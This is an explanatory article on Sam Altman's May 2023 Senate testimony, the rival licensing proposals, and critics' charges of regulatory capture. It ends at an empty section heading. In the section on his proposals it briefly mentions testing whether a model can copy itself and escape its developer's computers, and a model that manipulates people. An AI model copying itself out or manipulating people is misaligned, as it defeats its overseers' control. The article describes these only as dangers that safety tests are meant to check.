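# Reactions to Sam Altman's May 2023 Senate testimony and the charge of regulatory capture

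## What happened at the hearing on 16 May 2023?

On 16 May 2023 Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, told a United States Senate subcommittee that the government should create an agency to license the most powerful artificial intelligence (AI) models. OpenAI had released the chatbot ChatGPT less than six months earlier, and Altman had never testified before Congress. Senators of both parties received him warmly. Critics thought a market leader was asking for rules that might benefit it, and they called this regulatory capture, which means that a regulator or its rules serve the regulated industry instead of the public.

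The Senate Judiciary Committee's Subcommittee on Privacy, Technology, and the Law held the hearing. Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat who had been his state's attorney general for 20 years, chaired the subcommittee. Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, was the ranking member (the senior senator from the minority party). Nine of the subcommittee's eleven members and four other senators from the full committee attended, according to the official record, the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Oversight of A.I.* (2024). The hearing lasted almost three hours.

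Altman was one of three witnesses. He had co-founded OpenAI in 2015 and was a former president of Y Combinator, which invests in early-stage startups. Christina Montgomery was IBM's chief privacy and trust officer and chaired its internal AI ethics board. Gary Marcus, a professor emeritus of psychology and neuroscience at New York University, had founded AI companies and was well known for criticizing the methods behind systems like ChatGPT. That spring he had signed an open letter asking companies to pause work for six months on models more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest. He told the senators he had signed it to draw attention to the problems and did not think a pause was realistic.

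O'Brien (2023), in *Sam Altman pleads with Congress to regulate 'increasingly powerful' A.I. systems*, traced the concern behind the hearing from teachers' fears that pupils would cheat with ChatGPT to a wider unease about falsehoods, copyright and jobs. Altman and other chief executives had already been to the White House that month. Many senators also felt guilty about how Congress had handled social media. Section 230 had long shielded online platforms from liability for what their users post, and Blumenthal said that Congress had missed its chance to deal with the harms that followed. He wanted this hearing to begin a series that would lead to rules for AI. The Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee held its own hearing, *Artificial Intelligence in Government* (2023), at the same time, and Senator Alex Padilla of California went back and forth between the two.

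### The cloned voice

Blumenthal opened the hearing with a recording of an AI imitation of his voice. Beforehand, he had asked ChatGPT how he would open the hearing, and voice-cloning software trained on his Senate floor speeches read the answer aloud. The short statement covered the abuse of personal data, disinformation, inequality and biased algorithms, and ended with "This is not the future we want." Blumenthal welcomed his colleagues, announced some introductory remarks and played the recording. He "sat still and silent" while it played, according to The Washington Times (2023).

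Then he explained that neither the voice nor the words were his. He had also asked ChatGPT why it chose those themes, and it had cited his record on consumer protection and civil rights. He jokingly thanked Altman for that answer. More seriously, he asked what if the chatbot had endorsed Ukraine's surrender or Vladimir Putin's leadership, and the same voice had read that out.

The audience chuckled and smiled, Chang and Grisales reported in *A leader in artificial intelligence is urging Congress to regulate it*, an NPR radio broadcast. Chang called it "possibly the first time" that AI-generated audio had delivered an opening statement in Congress. Fox Business's *Senator kicks off AI hearing with deepfaked opening statement* (2023) described the voice as "eerily like the senator himself". Connecticut Public's *Blumenthal played his own deepfake to warn Congress* (2023) presented the demonstration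 as the warning he intended. Gizmodo's *Senators Are Obsessed With Deepfaking Themselves* was less impressed and treated it as part of a trend among politicians of having chatbots write their speeches and bills.

The worry behind it turned out to be sound. At a hearing on election deepfakes in April 2024, Blumenthal played a call in which a fake version of President Biden's voice urged people to save their vote for November instead of voting that Tuesday. Blumenthal said that a street magician had made it and needed no particular skill to do so, according to Tech Policy Press' *Transcript*.

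### What Altman proposed

In one sentence of his opening statement, Altman tentatively raised licensing, saying the government "might consider" licensing and testing requirements for developing and releasing models above "a threshold of capabilities". In this debate, licensing means a legal requirement to get permission, which the government can withdraw, before developing or releasing an AI model. The threshold is the level of computing power or capability above which a model would need a licence.

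Altman became firmer under questioning. Lindsey Graham, a South Carolina Republican, pointed out that nobody can build a nuclear power plant without a licence from a commission. Graham asked whether Altman's tools should also need a licence, and whether the agency issuing it should be able to take it away, and Altman said yes to both.

Altman gave the fullest version of his proposal in reply to John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, who asked each witness for two or three rules they would make if they were "queen or king for a day". Altman said he would form a new agency to license any effort above a certain scale of capabilities, with the power to revoke the licence and enforce safety standards. He would base those standards on tests for dangerous capabilities that a model would have to pass before release, including a test of whether it can copy itself and escape from its developer's computers.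 He would also require audits by experts from outside both the company and the agency.

OpenAI said it already did some of what Altman proposed. In his written testimony, which Digital Watch's *Oversight of AI* (2023) reproduces, Altman noted that before GPT-4's release an outside group, the Alignment Research Center, had made a preliminary evaluation of the model's ability to carry out certain autonomous actions. The new element was that such steps would be compulsory and an agency could refuse approval.

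Jon Ossoff, a Georgia Democrat, asked Altman to define which models would need a licence, since any law would have to contain a definition. Altman said the easiest threshold to set would be the amount of computing power that goes into a model. That threshold would have to change over time, because better algorithms get more out of the same hardware, and very capable models would eventually fall below a fixed figure. He preferred a threshold based on capability, which he thought more accurate but harder to write. When Ossoff asked for examples, Altman first offered to send them later, then named two: a model that can persuade or manipulate people, and a model that could help create new biological agents. He wanted lighter rules below the threshold so that start-ups, individual researchers and open-source projects, whose makers publish their models for others to use and alter, could continue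 their work. He told Peter Welch of Vermont that the pressure should be on OpenAI, Google and the few others in the lead.

Mazie Hirono, a Hawaii Democrat, said she could not picture a licensing scheme for such a vast technology, and that Congress could require labels on AI-generated images without one. Altman agreed. He said the scheme was "not for what these models are capable of today" but for the approach of artificial general intelligence, the field's term for AI that could match humans at most intellectual work. Licensing would therefore not have addressed the cloned voice that opened the hearing. Altman supported other measures for such problems, including labels on generated content and published test results.

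Altman's answers to Ossoff and Hirono are hard to reconcile. Earlier that morning he had told Hawley that the models' ability to manipulate and persuade was among his greatest concerns, with an election due the next year. If the threshold were the ability to persuade, GPT-4 was arguably already near or over it, depending on how much persuasion was required. A threshold based on help with biological weapons would be a different matter, but nobody at the hearing pursued the point.

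In *Questions for the Record*, his written replies to senators dated 22 June, Altman (2023) supported registration, disclosure and licensing for "future generations" of the most capable models. He compared the licences with those in air travel, power generation, drug manufacturing and banking. A licensee might have to assess a model's risks before release and adopt strong security. But he listed how to define the models and how to spare smaller firms an undue burden as open questions, and the answers would determine whom a licence would hurt.

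### The rival proposals

Montgomery asked for what IBM called "precision regulation": rules for particular uses of AI, with the strictest for the uses that could do most harm. The law would define those uses and make companies assess their effects, and people would have a right to know when they were dealing with a machine. IAPP, a body for privacy professionals, illustrated the difference between uses in its report by contrasting a chatbot that recommends restaurants with a system that decides on credit, housing or employment. Montgomery thought existing regulators could handle most of the regulation. When Graham asked whether the country needed an agency for the technology itself, she replied, "I don't think so", and allowed only that some tools might need a licence. Later, when Cory Booker of New Jersey pressed her more gently, she accepted that one could imagine a need for a specialised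 agency as well.

Hirono raised the main objection to IBM's approach of regulating AI by its uses. The same tool can write a joke or help with election fraud, and it is unclear how a rule about uses would tell them apart in advance. This problem is specific to general-purpose AI, meaning AI that people can put to many uses. A regulator of uses may act only after the model has spread everywhere. Regulating the models themselves would mean judging a system before anyone knows what people will do with it.

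Marcus's position was closer to Altman's. He supported a licence and an agency, but his model was the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which reviews medicines before they go on sale. A company would make a safety case, an argument that the benefits of its product outweigh the harms, and qualified outside scientists would examine it. An agency would continue to monitor products after release and have the authority to recall them. He also wanted public money for research into trustworthy AI.

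Marcus wanted the need for outside review to depend on how many people a product would reach. He was concerned with systems headed for 100 million users, and thought a release to one million or ten million might be acceptable because faults would show up while there was still time to correct them. His rule would have covered some 2023 products that Altman's proposed licence was not meant to cover. Marcus gave the example of ChatGPT's plugins, add-ons that OpenAI had released that spring. Within weeks they had led others to build Auto-GPT, a program that let a model use the internet and write source code. He thought an outside agency should have been satisfied about the security risks before such a product was released. He also pressed for openness about training data, which was not among Altman's three points to Kennedy.

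Hawley doubted that an agency would stay independent of the companies it watched, and asked instead, "Why don't we just let people sue you?" He proposed that Congress give private citizens a federal right to sue AI companies, including through class actions, over harms such as false medical or election information. Altman seemed puzzled and asked whether people couldn't already sue, then said that clearer laws would be welcome. Marcus did not want to rule out lawsuits but objected that they can last a decade or more and suit some harms badly. If a foreign government put out a billion pieces of misinformation, for example, it would be unclear who should sue and over which piece. Hawley answered that the threat of lawsuits alone would change how companies behave.

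Blumenthal had named liability among his own principles that morning. The official record has "liability" at that point, but the commonly used rush transcript by Hendrix (2023), in *Transcript*, has "reliability". The transcript includes a warning to check quotations against the video.

### Three kinds of capture

Critics of Altman's proposal used the phrase "regulatory capture" for at least three different complaints.

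Entrenchment occurs when rules cost newcomers so much that they shield established companies from competition. In 2023 the established companies were chiefly OpenAI, with its investor Microsoft, and Google. They could afford the tests, audits and lawyers required for a licence, but a small start-up might not be able to.

Dilution, which is nearly the reverse, is when companies work to weaken proposed rules, whatever they say about regulation in public. Near the end of the hearing, Blumenthal described industries that do this. They come to Congress in favour of "rules, but not those rules" and then turn out to dislike every rule proposed. He did not think the witnesses were like that.

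Agenda-setting comes earlier than either and means influence over which problems and remedies lawmakers consider. A company gains it through access, expertise or prestige. Blumenthal unintentionally gave an example when he thanked Altman and Montgomery for meeting senators privately and for "helping to guide what we're going to do".

People who use one phrase for all of these can misunderstand each other. A company that hopes to shut out rivals has a reason to want demanding rules, while one that hopes to be left alone wants weak rules or none, so evidence for the first charge may count against the second. The same rules can still serve both aims, and Marcus warned the senators about a regime that would change nothing for the large companies yet keep out "the little players". Agenda-setting does not require a selfish motive. Altman may have been sincere about the dangers, as Marcus, sitting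 beside him, believed he was, and the senators could still have come away with one company's idea of the problem.

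## Why was Altman welcomed, and why did that worry critics?

Dick Durbin of Illinois, who chaired the full Judiciary Committee, called the hearing "historic" and said he could not recall large companies coming before senators to plead for regulation. He said the industry was telling senators "stop me before I innovate again", though many of his colleagues had built careers on the belief that the economy does best when government stays out of the way.

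When thanking Blumenthal and Hawley for holding the hearing, Cory Booker called it one of the best he had attended in that Congress, and Peter Welch said he had sat through all of it and "enjoyed every minute". Booker also showed regard for Altman himself. He called him "Sam", while using titles and surnames for Montgomery and Marcus, and said he believed in the values Altman had described in their earlier conversations.

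John Kennedy went furthest in welcoming Altman. After Altman had listed his proposals, Kennedy asked whether he would be qualified to administer such rules himself. Altman said he loved his current job, and the room laughed. Kennedy then asked whether other people were qualified, and Altman offered to send him names. When Kennedy asked whether he made a lot of money, Altman said he was paid enough for health insurance and held no equity in OpenAI, and Kennedy told him he needed a lawyer or an agent. Critics seized on the question about Altman's own qualifications, which may have been partly a joke. The offer of names drew less attention, though a company that suggests its own regulators would have a much more practical kind of influence.

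Even Marcus told the senators that Altman's sincerity about his fears was physically apparent to someone sitting next to him, though television did not convey it. This carried weight coming from a well-known critic, but it was not an endorsement of OpenAI. In his opening statement, which Hendrix transcribed, Marcus had said that the big companies' plan boiled down to "trust us", and that OpenAI had drifted from its founding mission and was now largely beholden to Microsoft. He had also pointed out that Altman had not named his worst nightmare when asked. Altman then said he feared the industry would do significant harm to the world. Later in the hearing, Marcus told Booker that good values at the top offered limited protection because somebody else could buy the company.

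Blumenthal closed by saying that he sensed a willingness to take part that was "genuine and authentic".

The senators did ask some awkward questions. Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, wanted a commitment that OpenAI would not train its models on songwriters' copyrighted work without their consent. Altman replied that Jukebox, the OpenAI music generator she had tried, was a research release, not a product. When she pressed him on how artists would be paid, he said creators deserved control over their work. He had not given the commitment when her time ran out. Amy Klobuchar, a Minnesota Democrat, said her staff had got ChatGPT to write a tweet sending voters to an invented polling place at 1234 Elm Street. Jon Ossoff warned that the subcommittee would look "very harshly" on technology that harmed children.

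### Why this hearing was different

Axios (2023) noted that both parties usually grill technology executives, but they welcomed Altman as an entrepreneur who was keeping the United States competitive. dot.LA, a Los Angeles technology news site, contrasted the hearing with the antagonistic ones that leaders of Google and Meta, and TikTok's Shou Zi Chew, had faced, and judged that Altman had emerged "unscathed". Fung (2023) gave the fullest explanation in a CNN report, *How the CEO behind ChatGPT won over Congress*. Altman was plain-spoken where other executives had been wooden and lawyerly. He agreed that people could use AI to manipulate others on a large scale and that it would eliminate some jobs. Above all, he asked for regulation and persuaded the senators that he meant it.

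Asking for regulation cannot by itself explain Altman's welcome. MediaWell, a site of the Social Science Research Council, pointed out that Mark Zuckerberg also called for more regulation of his industry at his first congressional hearing in 2018, and that hearing was tense. Durbin was also being generous when he said he could not remember such a request. At Altman's hearing, Chris Coons of Delaware said that industry had been asking Congress for a data privacy law, and Montgomery told Durbin that IBM had been calling for AI rules for years.

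Axios' *AI leaders* (2023) reported that technology companies had usually asked for rules after their products became controversial, whereas some AI companies were asking before many people had adopted the technology. Fung wrote that OpenAI had not yet had a high-profile mishap, so the senators had no scandal to question Altman about.

Regret over social media was another major reason senators welcomed Altman. The week before the hearing, the Judiciary Committee had unanimously approved four bills on the abuse of children online, and Durbin could not remember it doing that on such an important issue. Altman was careful to distinguish OpenAI from the social media platforms, saying that it did not depend on advertising and was so short of processors that it would prefer people to use its products less. When Booker asked whether it would ever run advertisements, he replied, "I wouldn't say never."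 Fung thought Altman was offering members of Congress "a shot at redemption". Both parties could accept that offer, and Marcus said he was heartened to see them supporting the same things.

### The dinner on 15 May

On the evening before the hearing, Altman spoke to House members at a closed dinner in the Capitol. Mike Johnson, a Louisiana Republican, and Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, hosted it. Each was a vice chairman of his party's group in the House. Lieu had made headlines that year with a resolution, written by ChatGPT, that called on Congress to regulate AI. He said the dinner was meant to "educate members", according to NBC News' *House members to host bipartisan dinner with OpenAI CEO Sam Altman*. Johnson spoke of an "unprecedented threat" to humanity as well as extraordinary potential, and called the discussion an important part of getting Congress to act before it was too late.

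Lieu said in advance that more than 50 lawmakers had accepted. Fung put the audience at roughly 60, from both parties, which would be about one House member in seven. O'Brien wrote of "dozens". An anonymous guest told Fung that the members were "riveted" and that Altman had demonstrated ChatGPT "to much amusement".

On the afternoon after the hearing, Altman spoke at a separate event that House Speaker Kevin McCarthy attended. The New York Times reported on 7 June 2023 that he had met at least 100 members of Congress, close to a fifth of the total. More than half of them could have been at the dinner.

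Emily Bender, a professor of computational linguistics at the University of Washington, told Fung it was "very very bad" that the head of a company facing regulation could "present a magic show to the regulators" just before a hearing on the subject. Sarah Myers West is the managing director of the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry. She argued in a Washington Post story, which the institute excerpted, that the friendly hearing showed how effective intimate occasions like the dinner had been. But the dinner guests were House members, while Altman's questioners were senators, so the dinner can explain little of what happened at the hearing.

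Altman's private meetings with senators are better evidence for the same suspicion. While discussing the risks of more capable systems, Altman told Blumenthal, "You know how much I care." Blumenthal agreed, citing their private talks. Booker's faith in Altman's values also rested on private conversations. Both senators were thus telling the public to trust Altman partly because of meetings the public had not seen.

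### What the critics feared

In the days after the hearing, CNBC (2023) interviewed AI researchers who had not attended. They all worried about agenda-setting but differed on where the danger lay.

Meredith Whittaker, president of the Signal Foundation and a co-founder of the AI Now Institute, was struck by the praise for Altman, which at times sounded to her like "celebrity worship". She said people do not ask hard questions of someone they are fans of. She also thought the novelty of a technology executive saying "regulation" without scoffing could distract from what Altman was proposing.

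West thought senators were neglecting their job of holding companies to account, and her example was Kennedy's question about running the agency. In the Washington Post story, she also criticised the idea that AI is too difficult for Congress to understand, an idea she thought executives encouraged. Lawmakers who believe this will hand their responsibility to the industry that profits from AI. Kennedy had asked the witnesses to assume that many members of Congress did not understand AI, and then invited them to say what the rules should be.

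Safiya Noble, a professor at the University of California, Los Angeles, who studies racism in search engines, was concerned that the discussions left out researchers, community organisations and people whom these technologies had harmed. Most of the women she knew who had led the warnings about AI over the previous 20 years received neither White House invitations nor National Science Foundation money. She thought a photograph of that month's White House meeting with Altman, Sundar Pichai of Google and Satya Nadella of Microsoft showed that these executives had put themselves in charge.

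Margaret Mitchell, chief ethics scientist at the AI company Hugging Face, objected that lawmakers had started with industry leaders. She feared this had "primed" them to see the subject as the companies did, and said they could have asked the companies last. This is the most precise version of the charge, because it would hold even if lawmakers later heard from every critic.

Meredith Broussard of New York University suspected instead that OpenAI would try to weaken regulation. She said Facebook had for years announced that it was ready for regulation and then lobbied for the opposite. Whether her suspicion was right depends on what OpenAI asked for once lawmakers had draft legislation, and how friendly the hearing was has little bearing on that.

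### How much of the agenda was Altman's?

The subcommittee heard from more than just industry. Marcus testified alongside Altman and spoke bluntly about the companies. Blumenthal promised further hearings with academics and other experts, and the Senate Judiciary Committee published the record of the next one, held on 25 July 2023. Outside groups also sent written submissions, including a report by the Center for AI and Digital Policy that fills more than 1,200 pages of the May hearing's official record, though its inclusion does not show that anyone read it.

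Some critics had better access than the coverage suggested. West had been a senior adviser on AI at the Federal Trade Commission. Other experts told CNBC that they and their colleagues had been talking to government about AI all along, though without a dinner or much press attention. Mitchell testified before the same subcommittee on 17 September 2024, as the witness list Hendrix published shows. That partly answers Noble's complaint about missing voices, but not Mitchell's, because she appeared sixteen months after Altman.

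Lawmakers also had a reason to start with a company like OpenAI. Marcus complained that nobody outside the company knew what data GPT-4 was trained on, and senators who wanted to find out would have to ask someone like Altman. Ravit Dotan, who leads AI ethics work at the University of Pittsburgh and at a start-up, told CNBC it made sense to consult large companies as long as they did not dominate. She found some senators well informed but wished they had pressed for more. When Altman said AI would eventually create better jobs, for instance, nobody asked what OpenAI would do for workers who lost theirs in the meantime.

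Whether senators took their ideas from Altman is a more direct test, and the evidence on it is mixed. Welch had introduced a bill for a commission to oversee digital platforms the year before. Graham brought up the nuclear licence himself and pushed the witnesses towards it. Blumenthal had his own proposals, including independent testing and labels like those on food. Towards the end, Altman said it was appropriate that they had spent most of the time on current risks, but asked them to make time for the dangers of more capable systems as well. His request suggests that he had not set the agenda.

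Several of the researchers CNBC spoke to wanted the government to concentrate on enforcing existing law, and Mitchell expected a new agency to slow regulation down, because the government could not properly fund the agencies it already had. IBM's Montgomery had made a similar case to the senators for relying on existing regulators, but it got a much colder reception than Altman's proposal for an agency. Graham told her he could not understand how anyone could think an agency unnecessary for such a technology. This reception is equally consistent with Altman having influenced the senators and with Graham having made up his mind beforehand. Distinguishing the two would require knowing what each senator thought before meeting Altman.

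The tone of a hearing is a poor guide to what lawmakers will do. Coons admitted that years of hostile sessions with social media executives had produced no meaningful regulation of their companies. A warm welcome also doesn't depend much on the message. When Altman next testified, in May 2025, he warned the Senate Commerce Committee against rules that would slow American AI down, and the lawmakers were again welcoming. Fortune (2025) described them as "largely friendly and deferential". Friendliness matters more because it may lead lawmakers to leave questions out, such as the one about displaced workers that Dotan had wanted someone to ask.

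Altman's access to lawmakers is likewise easier to document than its effects. In June 2026 Semafor reported that Altman was back in the Capitol to see congressional leaders, including Johnson, who had hosted him at the 2023 dinner and had since become Speaker of the House. He was also due to meet Senator Bernie Sanders, who wanted the government to take half the equity of the leading AI companies.

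## Would licensing have protected OpenAI from competition?

Near the end of the hearing, Senator Peter Welch, who had decided that an agency was needed to regulate AI, asked the witnesses what could go wrong with one. Altman said that rules might slow American companies enough for China or someone else to overtake them, and might impose a burden that "a company like us could handle but a smaller one couldn't". Marcus agreed with both points and added "the other obvious peril", regulatory capture.

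Some press accounts attributed the phrase "regulatory capture" to Altman. Kahn (2023), in *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman tells senators he wants to see A.I. licensed*, a Fortune column, wrote that Altman had told Welch he saw a danger of regulatory capture. The Verge, in *The Senate's hearing on AI regulation was dangerously friendly*, reported that Altman "too" had mentioned it. In both the official transcript, the U.S. Senate's *Senate Hearing 118-037*, and Hendrix's rush transcript, Marcus uses the phrase and Altman does not. The mistake is understandable, because Altman had just described much the same problem without naming it.

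Senators of both parties had similar worries. Hawley had doubts about an agency because, he said, 100 years of history showed that agencies "usually get captured by the interests that they're supposed to regulate". Blumenthal warned that rules could "enable the big guys to get bigger" and that companies would "run circles around" any agency that lacked money and scientists. He could think of five failures for every success in government regulation, and his examples of agencies with such a record included the FDA, which Marcus had just recommended as a model, and the International Atomic Energy Agency, which Altman had cited as a precedent. Nobody at the hearing worked out whether these warnings applied to Altman's proposed licence.

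### How a licence can keep rivals out

The economic argument behind the warnings goes back to George Stigler of the University of Chicago. In *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971), he argued that industries often want regulation because the state can do things for companies that they cannot do for themselves, such as keeping new competitors out of a market or holding back a substitute product. Butter producers, for instance, would like it to hold back margarine. Stigler pointed out that the US airline regulator had not let a single new major carrier start up since 1938. Companies organise to get such rules because they gain a lot from them, while each customer loses too little to organise against them.

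With AI, the simplest barrier would be cost. Tests, audits and lawyers cost roughly the same whether the applicant is large or small. Suppose a licence costs $5 million a year. A company with $1 billion in revenue would spend 0.5% of it on the licence, and a company with $20 million would spend 25%. If the smaller company is exempt because its models fall below the threshold, it pays nothing until one of them approaches the frontier. By then the licence may be a minor expense. If training the new model costs $100 million, the licence adds 5% to the cost.

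A well-placed threshold would therefore remove most of the damage from fees, but delay is harder to deal with. OpenAI spent more than six months testing GPT-4 before releasing it, and had other products to sell in the meantime. A start-up with one model and a year of funding could not have waited as easily. In his written answers to senators, Altman also described an internal safety board that already reviewed models likely to be much more capable than their predecessors. A law requiring such reviews would have meant less new work for OpenAI than for a rival that had to set them up from scratch.

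The agency would also have needed the industry's help. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026), a legal paper, attributes the risk of capture in AI to rapid innovation, concentrated resources and how much more the companies know than their regulators. Officials who know they lack expertise turn to people who have it, many of whom work for the dominant companies. Margaret Mitchell of Hugging Face told The Verge that good regulation needs standards that companies cannot easily bend to their advantage. Her example was Clearview AI, a facial recognition firm that sold its product to police as "100 percent" accurate, a figure that experts said came from skewed tests. An agency that could not design its own tests for dangerous capabilities would have had to trust tests designed by OpenAI or Google.

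In 2023 OpenAI mainly sold access to models that stayed on computers under its control, so it could cut off a user or tighten a safeguard. Once a developer publishes a model for anyone to download, users can remove its safeguards and the developer cannot get it back. Kahn thought open-source companies would struggle with licences for this reason. He also considered them among the biggest threats to OpenAI's business, because their models were free, smaller and cheaper to train. If a licence had required lasting control over how people used a model, no openly released model above the threshold could have qualified, however much its developer spent, and OpenAI would no longer have had to compete with such models.

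The lawsuits that Hawley preferred to an agency would have avoided some of this, because nobody would have needed permission to start a business. But they could still have favoured large companies. Hawley asked how IBM would like to face a $100 billion suit, but a far smaller one would bankrupt a start-up. Altman's written answers also suggested that liability should depend partly on whether a developer had built reasonable safeguards, and open-source developers would have had trouble meeting that standard too.

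### Objections from start-ups and open-source developers

Clem Delangue, the chief executive of Hugging Face, which hosts openly released models, compared a licence to train models to "a license to write code" and expected it to "further concentrate power in the hands of a few". Emad Mostaque, who ran Stability AI, the company behind the image generator Stable Diffusion, told The Verge that regulation "invariably favours incumbents". This is broadly true of laws that impose fixed costs and exempt nobody, but not of all regulation, since antitrust law can restrain incumbents.

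Free-market writers made the same complaint. Econlib, an economics site, published an argument that OpenAI could protect its profits through costly innovation or "reduce the number of firms entering the market by government fiat". OpenAI might have gained from licences in this way, but that does not show it asked for them for that reason.

Jeremy Howard, a co-founder of the AI research and teaching group fast.ai, was concerned about more than market share. In *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* (2023), he argued that strict licensing and surveillance of models would concentrate power and might roll back the gains of the Enlightenment. He thought society needed the means to defend itself as well as protection by those in authority.

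The most detailed case against licences came from two Princeton computer scientists, Kapoor and Narayanan (2023), in *Licensing is neither feasible nor effective for addressing AI risks*. They first argued that people with bad intentions would train models without a licence, so to enforce the rules the government would have to monitor data centres for customers using a great deal of computing power. This monitoring would become harder as training became cheaper. The cost of training an image classifier to a given standard fell by a factor of 44 between 2012 and 2019, halving about every 15 months.

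Their more recent example was Falcon, then one of the most capable open language models, which took 384 Nvidia processors 60 days to train. They estimated the cost at less than $1 million. At the cloud prices they quoted, $1.44 to $4.10 an hour for each processor, the training would have cost between $800,000 and $2.3 million, so their estimate assumes a rate near the low end of that range. Many companies could have afforded even the higher figure.

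Kapoor and Narayanan also thought that licences could make AI more dangerous by leaving everyone dependent on a few models. If thousands of applications use the same model, attackers can exploit one flaw in all of them. If many employers screen applicants with the same model, a candidate it marks down may be rejected by all of them. Licensed companies could also dismiss their critics as outsiders who did not understand the technology.

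These objections are in some tension, because a licence that nobody can enforce will not keep many rivals out. Both could be true if honest start-ups obeyed the law and reckless developers ignored it, which would be bad for competition and for safety. Kapoor and Narayanan accepted that licensing only the most powerful models might be more feasible, but said it would gain a few years at most. They saw little value in that, though someone who expects dangerous models soon might value those years highly.

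Sarah Myers West of the AI Now Institute told The Verge that licensing might instead become a "superficial checkbox exercise", after which companies would carry on as before and face no real liability when their systems went wrong. A licence that easy to get would hardly have kept competitors out, so her objection gives little support to the charge that licensing would have protected OpenAI.

### The defence by threshold

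Altman answered the charge of entrenchment by arguing that regulation should exempt less capable models. In the days after the hearing, he posted on Twitter that regulation should take effect above a threshold of capability, according to the newsletter *What Did OpenAI Do This Week?* (2023). He added that regulatory capture was bad and that the government should leave models below the threshold alone. Later that month, he and two colleagues wrote that companies and open-source projects should be free to develop models below the threshold without "burdensome mechanisms like licenses or audits". In remarks published by Fast Company, he said the threshold should be "very high" and called the accusation of capture "transparently, intellectually dishonest".

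Joanna Bryson, a professor of ethics and technology at the Hertie School in Berlin, saw the exemption as part of the problem. In *OpenAI reveals the anti-regulatory intent of its regulatory disinformation*, Bryson (2023) took it to imply that AI and software are not products, as if the ordinary rules for products did not apply to them. She also accused Altman of asking governments to help him and his backers keep their hold on the market. Brookings, a Washington think tank, published a milder objection, that licensing alone was not enough, especially if it covered only the most capable models.

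How much the threshold would have protected small developers depended on where it was set. One of the capabilities Altman had suggested to Jon Ossoff as a threshold was influencing people's beliefs. Kahn pointed out that open-source alternatives to ChatGPT could already do this, and that there were also some open-source models for designing chemicals or pathogens. Thresholds at that level would have caught some of the projects Altman wanted to spare. Altman also told Welch that smaller developers would still have "to comply with things", without saying what.

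Even a threshold that exempted small developers in 2023 would not have done so for long. As training costs fall, a start-up can afford a capability that only OpenAI and Google could afford a few years earlier, and under a threshold based on capability it would then need a licence. A threshold based on computing power would have the same effect if the government lowered it as algorithms improved, which Altman had told Ossoff might be necessary. The government could instead keep raising the threshold so that only the leaders stayed above it, but it would then stop licensing capabilities it had once considered dangerous. Altman told Welch that "you can still cause great harm with a smaller model".

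This is a conflict between two aims of licensing, and better drafting would not remove it. *AI Regulation Has Its Own Alignment Problem* (Guha, Lawrence and colleagues, 2024) found such conflicts across proposals for disclosure, registration, licensing and auditing, and argued that the more concrete a rule becomes, the clearer the trade-offs between its aims.

The case for accepting some loss of competition depends on how dangerous frontier models might be. Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, who included several OpenAI employees, made that case in *Frontier AI Regulation* (2023). They argued that dangerous capabilities can appear unexpectedly, that developers cannot reliably prevent misuse of a deployed model, and that capabilities spread quickly. They wanted safety standards, registration and reporting, and a way to make companies comply, which they thought might require licences. If they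 were right, the fact that an open model cannot be recalled is a reason to require permission before its release.

When Cory Booker asked whether it was dangerous for only a few companies to make the leading models, Altman said he saw "benefits and danger" in it. He argued that if fewer companies made the most advanced AI, the government would have fewer to watch carefully. He expected the number to be small anyway because of the resources required, but large enough to give consumers a choice. But Marcus feared "technocracy combined with oligarchy", with a handful of companies shaping people's beliefs.

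When Booker returned to the subject, Altman said the technology was becoming more democratic through the many businesses building products on OpenAI's models. But those businesses were OpenAI's customers, and their success did not give OpenAI any competitors.

Licensing would probably have protected OpenAI from only some of its rivals. Google and Anthropic had the money and staff to get a licence, and Kahn expected both to support licensing. Start-ups with small models would have been largely unaffected for some years. The developers with the most to lose were well-funded ones that wanted to publish models near the frontier, such as Meta, which released Llama 2 that July. The effect on them would have depended on whether a licence allowed open release, and Altman did not tell the senators whether it should.

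### What Altman stood to gain

Altman told John Kennedy that he had no equity in OpenAI, which suggested that he would not profit from keeping rivals out. He held no shares directly, but he had an indirect interest through a Y Combinator fund that had made a small investment in the company before he worked there full-time. He did not mention this interest to Kennedy, and OpenAI later disclosed it on its website. A chief executive gains influence and reputation from a company's success whether or not he owns any of it, so the size of Altman's stake is weak evidence about his motives.

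Licensing could have been a good idea even if OpenAI supported it out of self-interest. Companies that make smoke alarms profit from laws requiring them, and the alarms still work. Self-interest is a reason to look closely at the details, especially who would be exempt and who would design the tests, and to ask whether people with nothing to gain support the proposal. Marcus did, though he was among OpenAI's harshest critics. Mitchell told The Verge that she could imagine licences for individual developers who train models above some threshold, although Delangue, who ran the company she worked for, opposed licensing.

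Opponents of licensing also had interests at stake, since Delangue and Mostaque led companies that a licence might have hurt. Lazzaro (2023), in *The not-so-subtle self-interest behind tech warnings not to 'stifle innovation'*, likewise suspected people in the industry who argued against regulation of self-interest. Kahn noted a report in The Information that week that OpenAI was itself preparing to release an open-source model. He was unsure of the strategy and wondered whether Altman was hedging his bets.

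### Research on capture in AI policy

Wei, Ezell and colleagues interviewed 17 AI policy experts for *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (2024), asking what would count as regulatory capture in the United States and how companies were trying to achieve it. The experts worried less about entrenchment than about industry influence leading to no regulation, weak regulation, or regulation that put too much weight on some goals at the expense of others. They mentioned agenda-setting most often as a channel of influence, in 15 of the 17 interviews. Advocacy came up in 13, and influence over academic research in 10. These counts reflect the concerns of a small group and do not measure how often companies succeeded.

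More recent work also gives reasons to doubt that entrenchment is usual. In *Anti-Regulatory AI* (2025), Yew and Judge argued that companies use "AI safety" to resist oversight, which would be dilution rather than entrenchment. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) opposes a central AI regulator, partly because of the risk of capture, but describes the technology industry as "remarkably unlikely to lobby for regulatory moats" in recent decades. Large companies have more often turned existing rules to their advantage. If OpenAI wanted licences to protect it from competition, it was behaving unusually for its industry, but it may still have wanted them for that reason.

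The same paper describes a danger that hardly came up in the argument over Altman. Any of the many established groups whose livelihoods AI threatens, including lawyers, teachers, media companies and the healthcare industry, might try to influence a central regulator. If they got it to hold AI back, OpenAI would suffer along with its competitors.

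## Did OpenAI's lobbying match what Altman told the Senate?

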